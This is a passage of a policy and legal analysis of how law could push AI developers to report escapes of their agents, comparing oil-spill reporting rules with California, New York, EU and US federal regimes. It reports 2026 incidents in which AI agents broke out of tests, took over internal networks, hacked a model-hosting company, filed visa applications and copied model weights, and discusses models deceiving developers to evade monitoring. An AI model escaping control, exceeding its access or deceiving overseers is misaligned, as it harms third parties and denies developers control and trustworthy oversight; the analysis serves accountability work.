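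EPA could also put pressure on the states, because many of them run federal environmental programs on its behalf and it can withdraw that authority if a state can no longer enforce the rules properly. Texas narrowed its audit law in 1997 after negotiations with EPA, so that the protections no longer applied in criminal cases. Even a generous state law typically gives no immunity from federal enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits*. An AI developer would face the same problem if one state protected its reports but other states, the federal government and foreign countries did not.

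### A privilege that courts rarely accept

Companies have also asked judges to protect internal reviews even where no statute does, under the self-critical analysis privilege. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings about the hospital's care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticizing one another's work if lawyers could read what they said.

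Courts that consider the privilege usually ask whether the material comes from a party's critical review of itself, whether the public has a strong interest in such reviews continuing, whether disclosure would discourage them, and whether the party expected the material to stay confidential and kept it so. Few companies meet all four conditions. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The court reasoned that companies have many reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits, and would not stop because an opponent might read the minutes.

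A federal court in Florida protected some environmental reports from disclosure in *Reichhold Chemicals v. Textron* (1994), a dispute between companies over the cost of cleaning up old pollution. The judge limited the privilege to reviews of past conduct and would not have applied it against the government. According to EPA, federal courts have unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for environmental audits in government investigations.

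An AI developer that reviewed old test runs could make a somewhat better argument for the privilege than the cruise line, because searching billions of runs is expensive and a company can easily decide not to do it. But the precedents conflict so much that no lawyer could promise the developer protection in advance. An uncertain privilege gives a company little reason to start an audit, and if a judge grants the privilege after the audit is finished, the only effect is to keep evidence from the victim.

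### Reporting a spill under strict liability

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in response to the Exxon Valdez disaster. Under the act, whoever runs a ship or facility that spills oil into American waters must pay for the cleanup, for damage to property and natural resources, and for lost earnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* describes this liability as strict, and as joint and several, which means the victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. A second law, usually called Superfund, imposes similar liability for cleaning up hazardous chemicals.

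Both systems also require a report. Under the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, a person in charge of a ship or facility must notify the government "immediately" after learning of a harmful discharge into water. The chemical law also covers releases into air and soil, and its reporting rules in the U.S. Code differ in several respects.

| | Oil and chemicals spilled into water | Chemical releases under Superfund |
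|---|---|---|
| When the duty to report begins | On learning of the discharge | On learning of the release |
| Maximum prison term for silence | 5 years | 3 years, or 5 for a repeat offense |
| What prosecutors may not use against the person who reported | The notice | The notice and any evidence obtained by following it up |
| Who has this protection | Human beings only | Any person who had to report, including companies |

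Congress made the duty to report easy to recognize. According to EPA's *CERCLA Section 103 Release Notification*, it covers any release of a listed chemical above a fixed quantity within 24 hours. The statute sets one pound as the default quantity, and the definition of "release" includes "escaping". For oil, EPA's regulations generally treat a visible sheen on the water as enough to require a report, so a ship's engineer can recognize a reportable spill without legal advice.

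The limit on using the notice began more as a constitutional safeguard than as a reward. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, so a law that orders a captain to report a spill can't easily let prosecutors use the report to convict him. Companies have no such right, which may explain why Congress restricted the protection for oil spills to individuals in 1990.

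None of this protects anyone from damages or civil fines. Environmental Law Reporter's *Water Act's Oil Spill Notification Rule Survives Constitutional Challenges* describes how people who had reported spills complained that the government used their notices to sue them for money. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *United States v. Ward* (1980). Oil had escaped into a creek from L. O. Ward's drilling site in Oklahoma. He reported it, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. The Court held that the fine was a civil penalty, so the government could use his report to impose it.

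The Exxon Valdez case shows how much it matters whether the protection covers evidence derived from a report. In March 1989 the tanker ran onto a reef in Alaska, and about twenty minutes later its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard that it was leaking oil. The oil law then barred the use of evidence derived from a report against the person who made it. A jury convicted Hazelwood of negligently discharging oil, but an Alaska appeals court overturned the conviction in 1992 because the evidence had come from an investigation that his call started. The state's supreme court disagreed the following year. It held that prosecutors could use evidence they would inevitably have discovered without the call, and the authorities would almost certainly have found a leaking tanker on a reef. Congress had already removed the protection for derived evidence in oil cases in the 1990 act.

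Admitting a spill after investigators have learned of it doesn't satisfy the duty to report it either. In *United States v. Fredericks* (1999), a case in the District Court of the Virgin Islands, a ship pumped enough oil into a bay for passengers to notice, and crew members tried to disperse it with detergent. The defendant argued that he had notified the government by admitting the discharge when an investigator interviewed him. The court called this "absurd" because the investigator had already gathered evidence from other sources.

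### A liability cap that silence forfeits

Spillers also have a financial reason to report. The Oil Pollution Act limits how much a responsible party must pay for a single spill. The U.S. Code sets the limit for a large double-hulled tanker at $1,900 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size) or $16 million, whichever is greater. The limit is all removal costs plus $75 million for an offshore oil platform, and $350 million for facilities on land. The government must raise these amounts for inflation.

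A party loses the liability limit if it "knows or has reason to know" of the spill and fails to report it as the law requires, or if it refuses to cooperate reasonably with the cleanup. Under a separate provision, anyone who fails to report loses the few complete defenses to strict liability, such as an act of war or a disaster caused solely by an unconnected third party. Superfund has a similar penalty for owners of old waste sites who knowingly failed to tell the EPA that the sites existed.

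At the statutory rate, the owner of a double-hulled tanker of 50,000 gross tons has a liability limit of $95 million. Suppose the owner has a 30 percent chance of being identified if it hides a spill, leaving aside fines and prison for now.

| Damage from the spill | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding if silence forfeits the limit | Expected cost of hiding if the limit always applies |
|---|---|---|---|
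| $50 million | $50 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $95 million | $95 million | $28.5 million | $28.5 million |
| $200 million | $95 million | $60 million | $28.5 million |
| $400 million | $95 million | $120 million | $28.5 million |
| $1 billion | $95 million | $300 million | $28.5 million |

A liability limit encourages reporting only if the owner loses it by failing to report. Reporting is then cheaper once the damage exceeds $95 million / 0.3, or about $317 million. This kind of limit works best for the largest spills, whereas a flat percentage discount gives away money on small ones.

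For smaller spills the owner still saves money by hiding, and the law needs something else to stop it. With a limit of C and a detection probability of q, the owner's gain from silence is

min(D, C) − qD

where D is the damage. The gain is largest when the damage exactly equals the limit, at (1 − q)C, or $66.5 million for this tanker. If fines, the risk of prison and lost business have an expected cost of at least that much, the owner does better by reporting a spill of any size. The duty to report and the forfeitable limit thus support each other. Criminal penalties matter most for spills the limit doesn't affect, and the limit matters most for spills so expensive that an ordinary fine would look small beside them.

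The "reason to know" standard also discourages deliberate ignorance. Failing to report is a crime only if the person in charge actually knows of the discharge, so an owner who never checks the gauges may avoid prosecution. But if the gauges would have shown the spill, the owner can still lose the liability limit. If an AI law copied only the criminal duty, a developer could avoid that duty by not reading its logs.

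The threat of losing the limit doesn't always give companies a reason to report, though. The limit never applies if the responsible party caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety or operating rule, so a company that knows it broke such a rule can't preserve the limit by reporting. Careful companies benefit most from reporting, as they do when they disclose an accident under negligence. Many ships also belong to companies that own nothing else. Once the damage exceeds everything such a company has, losing the limit costs it nothing more. Congress partly addressed this by requiring ships to prove that they could pay up to the limit, usually through insurance, but that proof doesn't cover the additional liability a company faces if it loses the limit.

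If the tanker causes $400 million of damage and its owner reports the spill, the limit also leaves others to bear $305 million of the loss. A federal trust fund, long financed mainly by a tax on the oil industry, can pay many of the unmet claims, as well as claims from spills whose source nobody has found. Without such a fund, victims would bear the losses that the owner avoids by reporting.

### Spills reported as smaller than they were

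Strict liability and criminal penalties don't guarantee accurate reports. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP told Congress that its best estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day, although some of its internal estimates were much higher. Government scientists eventually put the initial flow at about 62,000 barrels a day. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. BP couldn't have hidden the explosion, but it had a strong financial reason to understate the leak, because federal civil penalties for oil spills can depend on the number of barrels spilled.

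A smaller leak nearby lasted much longer. It began in 2004, when a mudslide during Hurricane Ivan toppled a Taylor Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The Coast Guard knew of the damage, but the public heard little about the continuing leak until 2010, when environmental groups monitoring the BP spill noticed another slick. Taylor maintained that only a few gallons a day were reaching the surface. A federally funded study in 2019 estimated the leak at 380 to 4,500 gallons a day. An AI developer could likewise report an escape promptly and then underestimate how many computers its agents had reached, either deliberately or because it stopped looking.

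### Discharges that nobody reports

The law has worked less well against ships that secretly pump oily waste into the open sea. This waste collects in the bottom of the hull, and crews must filter it or pay to unload it in port. Some crews instead bypass the filter with a hose called a magic pipe. The ship has usually left by the time anyone sees the slick.

Authorities confirm only a small share of the possible spills that satellites detect. The EU's satellite service flagged more than 7,000 in 2022 and 2023, according to a 2025 European Court of Auditors report on pollution from ships. Member states followed up fewer than half of the alerts and confirmed pollution in about 7 percent. Some of the other alerts were probably algae or other natural films, and some slicks had dispersed before an aircraft or patrol boat arrived, so the number of actual discharges is unknown.

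American prosecutors often can't charge a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas. But every large ship has to keep a log of its oily waste, and if the crew brings a false log into an American port, prosecutors can charge the company for it. They can compare the entries with the equipment on board and question the crew separately.

They still need somebody to tell them which ship to search. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court can give up to half of certain fines to people whose information led to a conviction, and these awards can be life-changing for a ship's engineer. After the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group pleaded guilty in 2007, twelve crew members received $437,500 each. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* found a magic pipe, photographed it, left the ship in England and told the British authorities. In 2016 Princess Cruise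 Lines agreed to pay $40 million, and the engineer received about $1 million.

These cases are better evidence of how investigators uncover concealed dumping than of how often rewards prevent it. A shipowner who knows that any sailor might report him has a reason to buy a working filter, but also to keep new recruits out of the engine room.

### How an AI escape differs from a spill

An oil spill is usually easier to trace than an escaped AI agent. A grounded tanker can be identified by the name on its hull, and laboratories can often match spilled oil to the tank it came from. An escaped agent usually works through other people's computers, so the victim's logs may identify only another victim's computer. A ship also can't spill more oil than it carries, which is why Congress could base the liability limit on the ship's size. The size of an AI developer doesn't limit the damage its escaped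 agent can do, especially if the agent has copied itself.

An escape is often more like a discharge through a magic pipe than like a tanker on a reef, in that the best evidence is in the operator's own records and outsiders may see a trace only after its source has gone. But even a ship that dumps oil must eventually enter a port, where inspectors can come aboard, examine the pipes and demand the log. AI developers have no equivalent point at which they must routinely show their records to an outsider. They may also delete those records much sooner. Superfund, by contrast, lets EPA specify records about waste sites that companies must keep for fifty years, and makes it a crime to destroy or falsify them.

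Protection for derived evidence also matters more when an incident leaves few traces. Alaska could prosecute Captain Hazelwood because the authorities would have found his ship without his call. If a developer reported an agent that had quietly visited a statistics server, investigators might never have discovered the visit otherwise, and nearly all their evidence would come from following up the report. A protection like Superfund's would shield the developer from almost any prosecution over the escape. The narrower protection for oil spills would not protect the company, and an engineer who made the report could stop prosecutors from quoting it but not from using logs they found through it.

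## What must AI developers report now, and what protection do they get?

Few laws require an AI developer to report an escape that hurt nobody. California, New York and the EU have reporting laws, but reporting an escape under them does not excuse the developer from paying anyone it harmed. California and New York require a report mainly after deaths, injuries or enormous property damage. The EU expects more, including a report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company, but that deadline comes from a voluntary code. The US government has no general reporting law for AI. It has relied on guidance, warnings and, since November 2026, a tentative suggestion that regulators should hold back.

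### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

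Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a death or bodily injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

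Suppose an escaped agent wipes a hospital's records. The developer must report the loss of control if a patient dies because doctors couldn't see an allergy warning, but can probably stay silent if the hospital only has to spend $40 million rebuilding the records. Even an escape that destroyed $900 million of property would not count as a reportable incident if it injured nobody and involved no deception, and neither would unauthorized replication on its own.

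California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, one penalty adds $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding an escape. In the earlier example, the developer gained by hiding once damages passed about $364 million, and California's penalty would raise that threshold by only about $500,000.

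New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must then report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of the 2026 disclosures with known dates, only OpenAI's same-day message to Hugging Face was clearly fast enough to meet such a deadline.

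The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered far more incidents. Developers would have had to report an "escape" of model weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, including its narrower definition of an incident.

### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

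*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The law's wording suggests this was because nobody died or was injured and the damage does not appear to have come near $1 billion. That leaves deception as the only category under which the break-in could have qualified.

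It is less clear whether that category applies. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and they gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But the state would have to show both that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The statute sets no threshold for a material increase, and an official could reasonably decide that a break-in at a company that hosts AI models did not reveal one.

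The developer applies this test first, usually before anyone else knows about the incident. If it decides that the risk did not increase materially, the state may never get to review that decision. A threshold based on facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether an agent entered somebody else's computer, would give the developer less room to interpret the test in its own favor.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the same point about state laws in general, reporting that they do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The deception category requires no actual harm, so it is the closest either state comes to requiring developers to report near misses. California's largest developers must also regularly send the Office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A summary might mention a near miss, but the law does not require developers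 to describe each near miss.

### The EU's rule on a model that copies itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial loss, so the wiped hospital records might well qualify.

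The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

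The Code names the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a model copied itself to a stranger's server, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to send an initial report. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A developer could argue that the Act itself requires one of its four harms, and that a copy sitting idle on a server has caused none. Relying on this argument would be risky for a company that had signed the Code, because the Code's wording weighs against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must follow the Act but not the Code's deadlines.

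The Act is less clear about unreleased models. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when several of the 2026 escapes happened. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that some duties apply before release. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. If the five-day limit applied, it ended on July 25, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20.

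| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
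| Must a developer report a model that copied itself but hurt nobody? | Only if it also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe | Probably as in California | Yes under the Code, arguable under the Act |

The EU's fines are the only ones in the table large enough to affect the decision much. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is $600 million. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, that adds $180 million to the expected cost of hiding, so hiding pays only when damages exceed about $691 million, up from about $364 million without the fine. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers. It must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when setting a fine, but the Act sets no fixed discount for reporting.

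### Who can read a report, and whether a court can

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. State officials can still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without companies' names, though readers could probably guess many of the names. EU authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. New York agencies can withhold trade secrets under the state's ordinary public-records law.

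None of these rules makes a report inadmissible in a lawsuit. A hospital that already suspected a developer could ask an American court to make the company hand over its copy, because an exemption from public-records requests covers only the state's copy. Confidentiality therefore protects a developer best against victims who don't know whom to suspect.

Two American cybersecurity laws go further. One, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours of a substantial attack. Nobody may use such a report as evidence in court or obtain it for a lawsuit, and regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on it. The protection also covers drafts and other documents that a company creates solely for the report, but not its ordinary logs. If the same rules applied to AI escapes, a jury would not see a developer's report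 admitting that the agent was its own, but the hospital could still use the developer's logs to prove it.

But Congress wrote the law for critical infrastructure companies that suffer attacks, so it doesn't clearly cover a developer whose agent attacks somebody else. The duty to report also depends on a CISA rule that was originally due in October 2025.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share technical signs of an attack with the government or each other. Nobody can sue a company for sharing this information properly, and regulators can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities. This protection might cover a developer that shares the route its agent took out of a test environment, but it doesn't cancel claims for the damage the agent did. The law was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met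 Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

In July, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, raised the same concern about Gold Eagle, a federal program in which AI developers and other companies share newly found software flaws and information about how their models behave. FDD warned that companies would hesitate to take part if sharing created liability, antitrust problems or bad publicity.

### The October guidance and the Super Intelligence Force

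No broad federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior before it causes concrete harm, as CNA explained in September. NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on October 16 that fills some of the gap. According to the National Law Review, the guidance recommends that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies the agent only passed through to reach its target. It also recommends that developers share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident at those organizations and, after making any reports the law requires, tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses.

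This is the clearest invitation to report near misses in American policy. Sending the reports to NIST and the NSA is also sensible because, like NASA in aviation, they cannot fine the companies that report to them. But the guidance creates no barrier like NASA's between the two agencies and the rest of the government, and it does not address legal privilege. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review therefore advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, the same practice that led companies to put less in writing after data breaches.

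The guidance could still affect lawsuits, because the same lawyers expect it to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. A developer that told nobody about an escape would then look careless to a jury. The agencies also recommend keeping model weights, network logs and records of rejected actions when these are needed to investigate an incident. A developer that follows this advice will understand its escapes better but also have more evidence for a victim's lawyer to request.

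On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal AI policy. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed 20 visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders added that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

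No statute backs this demand. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, and the officials did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. They put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

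Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, has said that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. In a television interview quoted by MeriTalk (2026), he also said that if a company's AI product hacks a website, "you are responsible". This sounds like strict liability, but a remark in an interview doesn't change the law courts must apply.

Anthropic's experience could discourage other companies from reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed. It reported harmless visa applications within about two and a half weeks of finding them, and the government responded with a public warning about delay. (MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 applications to between May and August 2026, which makes the later of the disputed dates more likely.) The warning may still be useful if it makes the next company report within days.

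Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The one-page accord contains voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them and outside review, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies later agreed to appoint the teams and auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by January 31, 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. An auditor might discover an escape the company had missed, but the main commitments do not include telling the government or the victim about it.

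### What the Force offered in November

At a meeting on November 12, the Force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, an unnamed official told Bloomberg. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' version of the Bloomberg story, presents this as a shift from threats to incentives.

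Other accounts describe different beneficiaries. CNA reported that an administration spokesperson described options under discussion for critical infrastructure providers to disclose attacks and security weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a request that regulators take no enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed, and quotes a statement about organizations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place".

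The second group of accounts is probably closer to what the Force meant, because it relies on quoted or attributed statements, while the version about AI companies comes from one anonymous official. If so, the relief would help the hospital, which might otherwise be fined for losing patient records, more than the developer whose agent broke in. But a developer's own systems can also be breached by its agents. In July, OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's internal network before they attacked Hugging Face.

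Either way, the Force only made a recommendation, and agencies can decide whether to follow it. The recommendation does not bind courts, state attorneys general, foreign governments or private plaintiffs, so the hospital could still sue the developer for its $40 million.

It also matters whether a company has to report to get the relief. Suppose a regulator would fine a developer $50 million for an escape and has a 30 percent chance of discovering it unaided. Reporting costs the developer $50 million, while staying silent costs $15 million on average, so silence saves it $35 million. If the regulator stops fining anyone for such incidents, the developer neither gains nor loses by reporting. If the regulator spares only companies that report, silence still costs $15 million on average and reporting costs nothing. The public accounts don't mention a requirement to report.

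Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so an agency could hold back for the 12 months of 2027 and bring a case in 2028 using what the company reported. A cautious lawyer would want a written promise that covers incidents reported during that period, no matter when the agency acts.

### What a company risks by speaking

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public about the safety of their products or conceal known weaknesses. A report of an escape could help the agency show that a developer's claims about its safeguards were false. According to Shorouk News, the FTC began moving toward legal action against AI companies over product safety within days of the White House accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Force. A company that confided in the Force would therefore be sharing information with the head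 of an agency investigating its industry, an arrangement similar to the one pilots rejected in 1975.

The FTC usually can't fine a company in a first case over deceptive claims. It can seek an order that puts the company under years of supervision, and it may seek fines if the company breaks that order. So even if the FTC promised not to act at all, the company would mainly be spared paperwork and embarrassment rather than financial loss.

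The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will organize criminal and civil enforcement, coordinate investigations and write guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance measures. That guidance could reward developers that report incidents, since the department already declines to prosecute some companies that voluntarily report crimes, cooperate and fix the cause. But an accidental escape may not be a crime, because the main federal hacking law requires intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to argue that the company knowingly or recklessly let its agent misbehave, a theory that CNA also raises.

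Several other bodies can demand information. California's attorney general can subpoena a developer's records even if state law did not require a report. A single public comment can prompt questions about incidents a company has not disclosed, as Senator Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI shows. Confidentiality under the federal public-records law doesn't bind Congress. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) notes that victims of one incident could bring several lawsuits, against the company that created the agent, the company that deployed it and the company it breached.

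Securities law, by contrast, gives a developer that is about to sell shares a reason to disclose incidents. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October. A company that sells newly registered shares is liable to buyers if its registration statement leaves out a material fact that it had to disclose, even if the omission was innocent. This liability is also strict, but it is for the omission, so a developer can avoid it by disclosing the fact beforehand. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion worth of shares while hiding a serious escape, and the price falls 10 percent when the news comes out. Buyers could claim up to $1 billion. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost is $300 million, more than the fixed cost of hiding in the earlier example.

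The rule applies only to escapes large enough to influence investors, so it would hardly cover a false tip in a web form. After the listing, the company faces narrower duties. It must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this requirement concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If its agent damages somebody else's server, the deadline might apply to the victim rather than the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, as opposed to a misleading statement.

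### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers at frontier developers. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

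This protection is broader in one respect than the company's duty to report. If a model has copied itself to an outside server but hurt nobody, the developer probably has no duty under SB 53 to report the copy. An engineer who reasonably believes the copy could kill more than 50 people can still tell the attorney general without losing her job.

But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who set up the test network isn't covered, and an ordinary software engineer who happens to find the logs may not be either. The law also doesn't protect an employee who calls the hospital or a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report a suspected violation of law to a public authority, but it helps little if hiding the escape was legal.

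New York's general labor law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and lets them go to the press under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public. If an employer penalizes someone after they make a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

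### Bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to employees and contractors across the United States who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who lost a job over such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Of the pending changes, this would be the most useful to an engineer who disagrees with her managers about an escape that no statute requires the company to disclose.

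Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. It would cover many escapes that California's threshold misses, because reporting would depend on the model's behavior rather than the number of casualties. Another Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking precautions under a "duty of care", a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability.

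*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. After an escape, such a board could establish what happened inside the developer, including facts the company had left out of its own report, but only if it learned of the escape.

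Some senators want to reduce companies' legal exposure instead. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy organization EPIC, criticizes a proposal to limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. Unlike the Force's recommendation, an act of Congress could bind courts, states and private plaintiffs. If it protected companies equally whether they hid an escape or reported it, victims would lose their claims and might get no information in return.

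## What would a safe harbor for reporting AI escapes need to contain?

A workable safe harbor would waive fines and punitive damages for a developer that sent a short notice within days, helped the victims and kept its logs. Victims could still use those logs in court. Reducing the compensation a developer owes makes sense only for very large escapes, and then somebody else has to pay victims the difference. The proposals published so far settle few of these terms.

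### Proposals for AI safe harbors

In its September brief, GovAI recommended pilot safe harbors to encourage candid and early reports. It also recommended requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its other recommendations include independent investigations of serious incidents, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules about which data developers must preserve. These measures would make an escape harder to hide, while a safe harbor would reduce the penalty for reporting it. A pilot seems sensible because the right reduction depends on how often hidden escapes are discovered, which nobody knows yet.

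Other proposals use "safe harbor" to mean protection for outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behavior can lose access to it under the company's terms of service. An auditor may also fear a lawsuit if a critical report lowers the company's share price. Their safe harbor would cover good-faith testing that meets certain conditions, such as following disclosed rules and not misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met them. The protection also must not leave a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

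*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, likewise supported legal protection for independent safety researchers and a system for reporting harm from AI. Protecting these researchers makes outsiders more likely to discover an escape, but it does not directly reward the developer for reporting one.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of shielding developers themselves, and warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit. Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about strict liability, are both listed as authors, though not every author endorses every claim.

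An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* from the AI policy think tank IAPS, does cover developers. It suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Read literally, this would do little after an escape that did damage, because the hospital's claim arises from its wiped records, not from the developer's report. For voluntary systems, IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

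### Extra damages for silence

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalizing developers for failing to report incidents, rather than rewarding them for reporting. If a victim won a lawsuit over an incident that the developer did not discover and disclose, the developer would owe extra damages on top of compensation. In an alternative version, the developer would owe the extra damages only if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident.

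The first version gives developers the strongest reason to search, but it would also penalize a developer that searched carefully and missed the escape. The second would spare that developer while still covering concealment and failure to search, though a court would have to decide what counted as a reasonable search.

He lists similar penalties for a developer that did not hire independent investigators or that skipped a precaution a comparable company used. After a catastrophe, officers and directors, who decide how closely anyone examines the company's systems, could personally owe compensation if the company had hired no such investigators.

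Victims give up nothing under this approach, but the extra damages matter only if victims find out whom to sue and the developer can pay.

### One escape under three regimes

An agent escapes from a test and destroys records across a regional hospital network, causing $1 billion in damages. Strict liability applies, and a regulator can add a $200 million fine. As in earlier examples, hiding the escape carries a 30 percent chance of discovery, which raises the damages by half, and $200 million in other costs. The expected cost of hiding is

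0.3 × (1.5 × $1 billion + $200 million) + $200 million = $710 million

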